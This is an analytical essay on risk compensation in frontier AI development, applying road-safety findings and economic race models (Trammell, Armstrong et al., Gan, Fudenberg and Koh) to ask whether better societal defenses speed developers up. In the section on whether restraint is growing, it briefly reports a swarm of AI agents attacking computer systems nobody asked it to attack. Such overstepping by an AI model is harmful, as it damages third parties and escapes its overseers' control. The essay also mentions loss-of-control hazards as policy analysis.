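# Do frontier AI developers speed up when society is better defended?

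## The question and what would count as an answer

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection has made each risky act less dangerous. The usual example is the seat belt. Belted drivers are less likely to die in a crash, so some may drive faster. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund described the hypothesis as the claim that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American car-safety rules, and researchers have argued ever since about how large the effect is.

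The same worry has reached AI policy, where some people suspect that a better-defended world will encourage developers to move faster and take chances they would otherwise have avoided. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, build systems that could help an attacker break into a hospital network or make a pathogen. One response is to protect potential victims by patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling vaccines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recommends heavy investment in such resilience because it spreads defenses across society, while restricting access to AI relies on a single chokepoint. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) adds that firms and countries that limit the damage from AI accidents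 could overtake rivals who reached advanced AI first.

That suspicion can be right only if developers now go slower than they could, at least partly because they think society is poorly defended.

### Whose caution, and about what

A 2006 review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, a Flemish road-safety research centre, lists the four factors that Hedlund used to predict whether people will compensate for a safety measure. They have to notice the measure, be affected by it (physically or in how safe they feel), have a motive to behave differently, and be free to do so. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, gives the example of protective beams inside car doors, which drivers can hardly compensate for because most don't know the beams are there.

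Each factor has a counterpart in an AI company. Its managers have to know about a defense and believe it works, so their decisions depend on the risk they perceive, which may be higher or lower than the true risk. The defense also has to reduce the risk that worries them. A vaccine stockpile, for example, gives a company no reason to release a model it is holding back for fear of cyberattacks. Revenue and the wish to stay ahead of rivals give the company a clear motive to speed up. Whether it is free to do so is less certain, since a shortage of chips or a government order can prevent it from speeding up however well defended the world becomes.

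Elvik, another researcher whose work the Flemish review covers, added a condition about past behavior. When authorities widen a narrow road, the drivers who will speed up are those who had slowed down because it was narrow. The equivalent for a developer is binding restraint, meaning caution that makes it go slower than it otherwise could and would. A company that publishes warnings about its models but ships every one the day it is ready shows no binding restraint, so it has none to relax when defenses improve.

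The seat-belt comparison is imperfect because a belt protects the person who chooses the speed, while patched hospital software protects the hospital. The AI company gains only indirectly, through lower odds of lawsuits, scandal or new regulation, or because its staff do not want to contribute to harm. A developer wholly indifferent to harm outside the company would have no caution for outside defenses to reduce. Risk compensation does not require concealment, which distinguishes it from moral hazard, a concept it may resemble. In moral hazard, one party shifts costs onto another who cannot observe its conduct, as when an insured driver takes less care than the insurer supposes. A developer would still be engaging in risk compensation if it publicly announced that it was releasing a model early because software was now better patched.

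Going faster is also different from making the world more dangerous. The share of a protection's benefit that extra risk-taking uses up is the offset, and Evans supplies a simple way to calculate it. Let ΔS_eng be the improvement in safety that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behavior, and ΔS_act the improvement that actually occurs. Then

ΔS_act = (1 + f) × ΔS_eng

where f stands for the behavioral response, and the offset is −f. Suppose that better patching would cut the expected damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks by 40 percent at the present pace of releases. Developers respond by releasing sooner, and damage falls by only 30 percent. Then f is −0.25 and the offset is 25 percent: developers have sped up, and the public is still better off than before. If damage instead rose by 10 percent, f would be −1.25 and the offset 125 percent, and the patching would have backfired.

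### Defenses outside the company and safeguards inside it

Societal defenses are protections outside the AI company, such as patched software, DNA synthesis screening, vaccines and export controls on chips. Developer safeguards are protections the company builds itself, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users, training meant to make a model behave as intended, and security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

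*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line. Capability-modifying measures affect which AI capabilities exist or who gets them. Adaptation covers measures that reduce the expected harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse." The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing scam emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognize the emails, or plant false documents among the real ones so that thieves can't trust what they steal. Societal defenses is a slightly wider category than adaptation because it includes export controls on chips, which are capability-modifying because they affect who can build a system at all.

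The words "holding fixed" matter a good deal here. Write H for expected harm, D for the strength of societal defenses and P for developers' pace. A small change in defenses then alters harm by two routes:

dH/dD = ∂H/∂D + (∂H/∂P) × (dP/dD)

The term ∂H/∂D is the effect of defenses on harm when pace is unchanged, which Bernardi and colleagues define as adaptation. The product after it is risk compensation, which is the response of pace to defenses multiplied by the harm that extra pace does. Their framework is for sorting policies, so it can reasonably leave this response out, but the omission is no reason to think the response is zero.

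In fact, Bernardi and colleagues anticipate one in the same paper. They observe that without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is to restrict openness. They suggest that adaptation could let society have more of the benefits of open release. More open release after defenses improve is a rise in P. They count it as a gain, and it may well be one, depending on the size of the offset. Harm can fall while exposure grows. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay by one of the paper's authors, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept rising.

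Confusing society's defenses with a developer's own safeguards leads to mistakes about cause. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported a public version less than three months later. A week before that, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had named "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model as the condition for general release. Those safeguards are the company's own work, so on that account the release suggests that a developer speeds up when its own safeguards improve. It is little evidence that patched software led to the release.

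### Scaling, internal use and release

Pace covers how fast a developer trains stronger models (scaling), puts them to use internally, and releases them. These can change separately. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic dates the first internal use of an early version to February 24, 2026, weeks before it announced that there would be no general release. Anyone who measured pace by public releases would have recorded a halt, even though the company's staff had the model. Anthropic also wrote in the card that it planned to keep monitoring the model's contributions to the company's own AI research. Those contributions could bring later models sooner.

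Different protections also reduce risks at different steps. Patches in hospital software limit what a malicious customer could do with a released model, but they do much less to protect against a model that damages its developer's own systems during internal use. A developer might therefore release sooner in a better-defended world without scaling any faster, so we can't infer much about training from an answer about release.

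### Delay and acceleration as one response

The same relation between defenses and pace sounds responsible when a developer says it is waiting because defenses are weak, and reckless when it says it is going faster because they are strong. But a developer that gives weak defenses as its reason for waiting cannot consistently deny that stronger defenses, with everything else unchanged, would have shortened the wait.

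Evans notes that the formula for drivers' behavioral response applies equally to changes that make driving safer and changes that make it more dangerous. The choice of description is often arbitrary, since the same difference in car size can be described as a move to larger, safer cars or to smaller, less safe ones. Swedish drivers responded in both directions after the country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid recounts that drivers sensed more danger and took great care, and deaths and injuries dropped sharply. Within about a year, drivers had got used to the new side and accident rates were back at their old level.

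Because of this symmetry, delays can also be evidence. Companies have good reason to publicize a delay made for safety but little reason to publicize an acceleration, so a search limited to announcements of speeding up would probably find almost nothing, even if companies do speed up. Bernardi and colleagues advise companies to release models in stages so that society has more time to adapt. How long such a delay should last depends on how quickly society adapts.

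The inference works only for delays that weak defenses caused, and stronger defenses shorten such a delay only until something else holds the developer back, such as unfinished safeguards. A shorter delay is not bad in itself. If a developer waits for patches and then releases, the delay has served its purpose. The worrying case is a developer releasing something far more dangerous because of modest patching.

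### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a developer responds to outside defenses comes in four grades:

- A written rule. The developer's published policy directs staff to weigh outside defenses when they decide whether to train, use or release a model. Because the rule predates the decision, the company cannot have invented it afterwards as an excuse. It can rewrite the policy, though, and a rule that never alters a decision restrains nobody.
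- A stated reason. The developer attributes a particular decision to the state of outside defenses. It may do this without any rule. Anthropic noted in the Mythos Preview system card that the decision against general release "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written framework for catastrophic risks.
- An action that fits the reason. If a developer says it is waiting for patches, the wait should last until patching has advanced, and it should apply to models that threaten unpatched software and spare those that do not. A release on a date chosen long before, with patching behind schedule, would not fit.
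- Grounds for thinking that the developer would otherwise have acted differently. The model was ready, customers would have paid for it, no regulator or chip shortage stood in the way, and the company still waited. Internal records that show managers moving a date after a report on outside defenses would be better still.

Only the last of these tests directly addresses causation. A company could have the rule, give the reason and act accordingly, and still do exactly what it had planned to do for commercial reasons. A developer may also respond to defenses without having written anything down. The tests can also provide evidence against risk compensation, for instance when a developer ends a delay even though defenses haven't improved since it began.

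### Why the pattern can mislead

Fear of a new capability can prompt both caution and defense spending. On its page for *Project Glasswing*, which gave software defenders access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations while withholding the model from everyone else. The model's strength explains both the spending and the restricted release. A comparison of defense spending with release dates would find more spending alongside slower release, which might suggest that defenses make developers more careful. A common cause like this can hide real risk compensation.

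Causation can also run the other way, because developers may fund defenses when they already intend to release a model. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's statement in April that its "eventual goal" was for users to deploy models of this class at scale. For a company with such a plan, defense spending is preparation, and the later release would follow the spending without being a response to it. Road researchers face a similar difficulty. German insurance data showed higher crash rates for cars with antilock brakes than for similar cars without them, but Evans allows that riskier drivers may have chosen the brakes. Researchers in Munich avoided this problem by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. Nobody can randomly assign AI companies to well-defended and badly defended worlds, and there are few frontier developers to compare. The remaining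 evidence is in the details of timing and in decisions that went against a company's evident interest.

A company's public reason may also not be its real one. TechCentral.ie, in *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, noted that the June release came as the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but a company that may soon sell shares has a commercial interest in both a new product and a reputation for care. Its safety statement could read the same whether or not that interest decided the matter. A company short of computing capacity could similarly describe a delay as prudence. Stated reasons deserve more weight when they go against the company's interests, for example when it gives up revenue it could have had or admits to an unflattering motive, such as fear of being beaten by a competitor.

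## When better defenses make a single developer take more risk

A developer that cares about safety and has no rivals can still respond to better defenses by accepting a higher chance of catastrophe. In *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) works out when this happens. His model has only one developer, so competition cannot explain any risk compensation in it.

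### The developer's choice

In Trammell's model, the developer deploys an AI system that either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. S is the safety work done by people outside the company, and C is how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. Outsiders settle S first, and then the developer chooses C. Trammell mainly has in mind research that makes AI systems safer, but S can also include patched software or a vaccine stockpile if it improves the odds of survival at a given C.

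The developer maximizes the probability of survival multiplied by what survival is worth to it:

EU = P(C, S) × (C + k)

Catastrophe has a value of zero, and k is how much better than catastrophe the developer considers life without AI. One unit of C is whatever increase in capability adds one unit to the developer's utility, so C measures benefit to the developer, which may not track computing power or test scores. Survival is certain when C is zero. It becomes less likely as C rises and, for any positive C, more likely as S rises. Trammell mostly uses the curve

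P = e^(−C/S)

Raising C increases the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. If S is less than k, the developer leaves C at zero. Otherwise, the developer raises C until these rates are equal, at C = S − k, where the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)).

When k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is 61 percent. If outsiders double S to 4, the developer moves to C = 3, and the probability of survival falls to 47 percent. It would have risen to 78 percent had C stayed at 1, so the developer's response offsets about 178 percent of the gain from better defenses.

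The result depends on the sign of k. If k is positive, safety work lowers the chance of survival, as it did here. If k is zero, the developer's added risk offsets safety work completely, and the chance of survival stays at about 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, meaning the developer thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe, the offset is only partial. Trammell considers a positive k typical, which seems right, since most people would prefer the world before advanced AI to extinction.

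A high offset does not mean that a developer is reckless. When S is 4, a careful developer with k = 3 chooses C = 1 and has a 78 percent chance of survival, while a careless one with k = 0 chooses C = 4 and has a 37 percent chance. If S doubles to 8, the careful developer's chance drops to 54 percent and the careless one's stays the same. The careful developer is still safer, but its chance falls because it had more caution to give up.

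The order of moves also matters. If the developer had to commit to a value of C before outsiders did their work, it could not compensate. Trammell thinks the real situation is somewhere in between, because developers respond after a lag, and the world is safer until they do. He also sets aside a different response, which economists call crowding out, where the developer does less safety work because others are doing more. An example would be a company that cut back its misuse monitoring because hospitals had patched their software, even if it released nothing sooner.

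### Safety as a fall in the price of capability

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots, which stand for capability, and potatoes, which stand for survival. If a government pays for better carrot farming, carrots become cheaper and the shopper will probably buy more of them. She may use the money she saves to buy more potatoes, or replace some potatoes with carrots.

Under the curve above, doubling safety work, S, lets the developer have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, and each extra unit of capability then reduces that chance by half as much as before. A developer with k = 0 uses all of this improvement to increase capability, so its chance of survival stays the same. When k is positive, survival has some value even without any AI, which makes survival and capability closer substitutes. The developer then increases capability so much that its chance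 of survival falls.

This also holds for curves other than the exponential, if more safety work lets the developer multiply C by some factor without changing the risk and some finite C is best for the developer. In a reply to a commenter, Trammell tries P = 1 − C²/S and finds that with k = 0 the chance of survival is two-thirds for any S. Another curve in the post, P = S/(C + S), has no best finite C once S exceeds k, because the developer then always gains from more capability.

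Some defenses instead make a modest system much safer and do little for an extreme one. Trammell recommends this kind, other things being equal, because it protects people from the system the developer was going to deploy anyway without making the developer more willing to release the one it is holding back. In cybersecurity, fixing the flaws that existing models can already find would come close. A defense that helps mainly against attacks that only an unreleased model could carry out would weaken the case for not releasing that model.

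### The ceiling on capability

So far, we have assumed that C could grow without limit. But more capability and wider deployment cost money, so even a developer with no safety worries would stop raising C at some point. Trammell calls this ceiling C̄. The developer behaves as before until S reaches C̄ + k. C then stops rising, so any further safety work improves survival.

With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, the chance of survival falls from 100 percent at S = 1 to 47 percent at S = 4, then rises to 69 percent at S = 8 and 83 percent at S = 16. Aviation probably followed a similar path. Trammell points out that if airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements led to more accidents because they attracted passengers, while later ones made each flight much safer because airlines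 had little left to gain from flying recklessly.

Trammell's example of an activity far below its ceiling is heroin. People use it much less than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous. He expects that if someone made it as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and would kill more people.

Trammell concludes that compensation should typically be more than full when two conditions hold: life without the technology is better than the catastrophe, and safety concerns keep use far below the ceiling (binding restraint, in the model's terms). He suspects that the second condition often fails, and that compensation is therefore usually partial. He also doubts that the switch at the ceiling is as abrupt in reality as in the formula. For example, making planes 1 percent safer would probably still make pilots very slightly more careless.

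### A worked example

A simpler version shows how much depends on the starting point. Its numbers are an illustration and estimate nothing about any real company. A developer picks a speed c between 0 and 1 to maximize

(1 + vc)(1 − rc)

Standing still is worth 1, v is the extra gain from full speed, and r is the chance of catastrophe at full speed. The actual risk is rc. Without the limits on c, the best speed would be

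c = (v − r)/(2vr)

| Gain v | Defenses change r | Speed c | Actual risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.25 to 1 | 10% to 20% | 300% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.25 | 0.67 to 1 | 20% to 25% | 250% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.2 | 0.67 to 1 | 20% to 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.67 to 1 | 20% to 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.2 | 1 to 1 | 40% to 20% | 0% |

In the top row, the developer starts at a quarter of full speed, with a 10 percent risk. Defenses halve the danger at every speed, which would have cut the risk to 5 percent if the developer had kept the same speed. But the formula now gives a speed of 1.5, so the developer goes to the maximum of 1 and the risk doubles to 20 percent. In the bottom row, the defenses are the same but the developer has four times as much to gain. It was already at full speed and cannot go faster, so the risk halves.

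A developer already at full speed cannot speed up in response to better defenses. If developers are showing little restraint now, defenses are more useful, because almost none of their benefit is lost to faster development.

The middle rows start from the same place and differ only in how much the defenses improve. A small improvement raises the risk, a somewhat larger one leaves it unchanged, and a big one halves it. While this developer is below the ceiling, every percentage point that defenses take off r adds a point to the actual risk. Once it reaches the ceiling, further improvements lower the actual risk by their full amount.

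Trammell also mentions policies that both improve safety and cap capability. If a regulator held the developer in the top row to its original speed of 0.25, the better defenses would bring the risk down to 5 percent as intended.

Taking more risk can still leave people better off. In the top row, the developer's expected utility rises from about 1.01 to 1.20 by its own estimate. Anyone else who valued full speed at more than about 0.17 would also gain, despite the doubled risk. The extra speed harms people who value full speed at less than that, or who think the developer has misjudged the danger.

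### When developers and the public disagree about the risk

One commenter on Trammell's post argued that developers misjudging the danger is the more realistic problem. Many safety researchers outside the companies also expect enormous benefits from safe AI and would accept some risk to get them. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell company leaders from outside safety researchers only by how they value different combinations of safety and capability. The commenter thought the two groups disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is.

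Trammell accepted that differing beliefs might well be the bigger reason some people work on AI capabilities and others on safety, but did not accept that the two groups want the same things. Suppose one person cares mostly about amazing outcomes for people alive in the next few decades, and another gives weight to all future generations. Trammell would guess that the first works on capabilities and the second on safety, and would expect to be right more often than chance.

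He also replied that a disagreement about the size of the risk doesn't necessarily change how compensation works. For example, a developer might believe the world is as safe as if outsiders had done twice as much safety work as they really have, and so choose C = 2S − k. Survival is then less likely at every S above k/2, but safety work still backfires when k is positive and helps when k is negative. A disagreement about how much each additional unit of safety work achieves would change the result.

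That reply works as long as C has no ceiling. If C has one, a developer that misjudges the size of the risk may not compensate at all. With v = 0.5 again, if the true r is 0.4 but the developer thinks it is 0.2, the developer goes at full speed and the true risk is 40 percent. If defenses then halve both the true and the perceived danger, the developer stays at full speed and the true risk falls to 20 percent. Overconfidence makes this developer far more dangerous than a well-informed one, but because it is already at full speed, it can't offset the better defenses by speeding up.

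The effect of defenses on risk depends on whether the developer judges them correctly. The developer in the top row of the table starts with correct beliefs and a 10 percent risk. If defenses halve r and the developer doesn't notice, it keeps its speed and the risk falls to 5 percent. If the defenses do nothing but the developer believes they have halved r, it goes to full speed and the risk rises to 40 percent. For this reason Trammell prefers safety work that developers underrate. Another commenter suggested telling people how little a measure has achieved when they overrate it. An accurate test of whether patches stop AI-assisted attacks could therefore be quite valuable, even though the test itself blocks no attacks.

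### Whether restraint is growing

In another comment on the post, one reader questioned whether the model applied to AI at all. The reader saw no "meaningful restraint" (their term for binding restraint) in the world at the time and thought it might never come, in which case safety work would be straightforwardly good.

Trammell largely agreed about the present but conjectured that the situation could change. In 2024 even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear of catastrophe was not holding developers far below the limit of what they could build. If a later system could bring utopia if it succeeded but carried a large risk, a developer would be more likely to stop well short of that limit, and better safety would then make it more willing to go further.

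The conjecture holds only if the danger grows along with the prize, because a bigger prize alone weakens restraint. In the worked example, raising v to 10 while r is 0.2 makes the developer go at full speed, because it considers so large a prize worth a one-in-five gamble. With v at 10 and r at 0.8, it slows to about 0.58.

Events in 2026 fit the direction of the conjecture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 but has become necessary. He cites two increases in danger: AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He explains 2023 somewhat differently from Trammell, saying that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from a delay. By the time Amodei wrote, Anthropic had also kept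 Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and in the autumn it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

It is much less clear how far below the ceiling this puts the company. The wait for a public Mythos-level model was short, and in November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), regards Anthropic as still racing to superintelligence with "woefully inadequate" safety standards. Most likely, Anthropic's restraint became real in 2026 but remained slight, amounting to a delay of weeks or a few months. That leaves only a little room for compensation.

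Defenses also last, which complicates the case for building them while restraint is weak. The commenter who asked about restraint described a future in which everyone holds back, but less than they would have, because earlier safety work made them less worried. A vaccine stockpile built this year could have that effect later. But the same commenter thought that much safety research also helps people agree on how high the risk is, which could make developers more careful.

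## How a race between developers changes the result

Trammell's developer has no rivals, so it loses only time by waiting, whereas a developer in a race may also lose first place. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the value of arriving first weakens caution, and many later models of AI competition build on it.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability c between 0 and µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can improve its chance of winning by lowering s. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

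Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n when the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance at

s = µ/(en)

or at total safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take every precaution.

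Armstrong and colleagues leave out protections outside the teams, but we can add them to the model by supposing that they stop a share d of the disasters the winner would otherwise cause. Cutting safety then adds less risk, so teams cut more of it. While they still have precautions to cut, the chance of a good outcome is (1 − d) × µ/(en), which falls as defenses improve. In the two-team example, defenses that stop a fifth of disasters would lower the risk from 50 to 40 percent if teams kept s at 0.5. Instead, teams halve s to 0.25, and the risk rises to 60 percent. Once d reaches one third, s is zero and further defenses lower the risk, much as they do for Trammell's developer at its ceiling.

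### Three labs and a clock

That model does not include time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a race would take. Gan follows competing labs through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety gets a fixed 5 percent. The lab chooses only the share x for capability research and keeps it constant throughout.

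Danger enters as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. The term h(F) is the monthly danger of using a system of that capability. The next term is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with the speed of progress, dF/dt. S is safety knowledge, which builds up over time and reduces both dangers. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

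A slower lab therefore reaches each level knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months exposed to danger at that level. Gan combines these effects into the "value of a month", V, which is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H, the total hazard over the whole period. If V is 1 percent, a month's delay lowers H by 0.01. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

### The hurdle for one more month

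A lab slows down only if the month is worth more to it than it costs. Catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. With N labs, each responsible for an equal part of the danger, one lab's month of delay lowers the industry's hazard by V/N. The month costs that lab r, the monthly rate at which it discounts the future, plus some of its chance of winning a commercial prize. The lab stops slowing down where

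V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Here κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that V must reach:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule slowed every lab at once, V would only have to reach r, because the hazard from all the labs would fall together and no lab would fall behind. Two things raise this threshold for a racing lab. First, its delay also protects its rivals, but it gains nothing from protecting them. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it raises the threshold from r to Nr. Second, the labs are competing for a prize, and one lab's head start lowers the others' chances of winning, which raises the threshold further.

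Gan's main case has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize worth half of what is at stake.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, without the hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
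| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

### How much of the speed the contest explains

Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50 percent research share at full speed is an assumption. At that share, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent, but discounting and the hazard externality together justify ignoring only delays worth up to 0.75 percent. The contest is the only other force in the model, so Gan sets κ at whatever value is needed to explain why the labs still refuse to wait.

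Nobody has measured the contest's strength. It is inferred from whatever haste the model's other factors leave unexplained. If real labs hurried because their managers underrated the danger, the same calculation would attribute that haste to the contest too. The fitted value is at least plausible. It implies that a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

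The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards supplies only 39 percent of the improvement. The average over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. Gan also models a case where full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. There the contest accounts for 69 percent of the improvement if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, for an average of 44 percent, so the contest is the larger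 factor only if the danger is very high.

Gan uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so every lab still faces the same hurdle and the race doesn't slow. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4 percent. If one lab alone adopts the common-rule pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, but the industry gets only about 27 percent of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone. This assessment covers only the incentive to go fast, not whether the audits would catch a dangerous AI system.

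### What better defenses do to Gan's race

The hurdle does not depend on the hazard. If outside defenses cut the hazard by the same percentage at every level of capability, V falls by that percentage while the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. A month of delay then no longer adds enough safety to be worthwhile, so the labs speed up until V reaches the hurdle again or they run out of compute.

The contest strengths Gan fits in an appendix imply that a month is worth about 6.8 percent when labs put 25 percent of compute into research, 8.3 percent at 50 percent and 8.9 percent at 75 percent. Because V rises slowly at the upper end, a small fall in hazard leads to a large rise in research. The table below shows this effect, calculated from Gan's published figures with the contest's strength held fixed.

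| Cut in hazard | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe at the old pace | Actual chance | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% | |
| 8% | 75% | 15.8 months | 72% | 77% | about 160% |
| 50% | 95% | 14.6 months | 50% | 57% | about 28% |
| 79% | 95% | 14.6 months | 25% | 30% | about 9% |

As in the single-developer example, small improvements in defense raise the chance of catastrophe, and large ones mostly lower it. Defenses must remove about 18 percent of the hazard before the chance of catastrophe drops below its starting level. Even the developers' strongest response shortens the takeoff period by less than three and a half months, because research has diminishing returns to compute. The added danger comes from developers reaching advanced AI with less safety knowledge.

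Gan directly tests a related case, changing how fast safety research produces knowledge while again holding the contest's strength fixed. With safety research 25 percent faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace. Instead, they raise their research share to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. With safety research twice as fast, the labs raise their share to the 95 percent maximum, and the chance is 44 percent instead of 32. Across these cases, the labs' speedup cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

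When safety research is three-quarters as productive as normal, the labs also race at the maximum, with an 89 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising productivity to the normal rate makes them slow down to 50 percent, so the improvement helps more than it would have at a constant pace. They slow down because waiting helps only if they learn something in the meantime. With no learning, delay would just add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. But when learning is already fast, an extra month has less danger left to remove.

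How a defense affects developers' pace may depend on whether the defense is still improving. If a patching campaign is fixing more flaws every month, a developer has some reason to wait for it. A finished vaccine stockpile lowers the danger at once, so the developer has less reason to wait.

### How far the result carries over

The hazard in Gan's model is loss of control over AI, and patched software or vaccines may reduce that risk only a little. Patches might make it harder for a runaway system to spread, but they don't fix what caused it to run away. These defenses help much more against misuse. However, an attack on a hospital would not wipe out every AI company, so the fear of a shared disaster that restrains labs in the model is mostly absent for misuse.

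The model probably also overstates how far labs could speed up. In the model, labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so the 45 percent of compute that serves customers counts as capacity that labs hold back out of caution. Real labs need the revenue from those customers. Gan acknowledges that including this revenue could change the speed of the race.

Labs in the model also cannot adjust their pace as they go or respond when a rival slows down. The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because no contest strength then makes labs choose the 50 percent share. In the low-danger case, discounting and the hazard externality push labs past that share even with no prize to win.

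### Two firms that can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other, each choosing a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold, but above it both firms risk losing all their profits permanently. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

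The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, moving forward exactly as fast as the threshold does. Racing together makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), at the price of the hazard. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more than pacing, even if both firms race. Either firm would abandon a pacing arrangement, so permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium.
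- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms do better under pacing, but neither can get there alone if it expects the other to keep racing.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead gains by pausing its race at the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive. They prove a stronger result for firms that care little enough about the distant future. When the hazard is low and these firms start level at the threshold, every equilibrium is a race that never ends.

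One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is 1.2. The firms can then pace themselves forever, and nobody is ever exposed to the hazard. If defenses cut the hazard by two-thirds, to 0.4, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium but racing is. Firms that race forever at that level are certain to meet disaster eventually.

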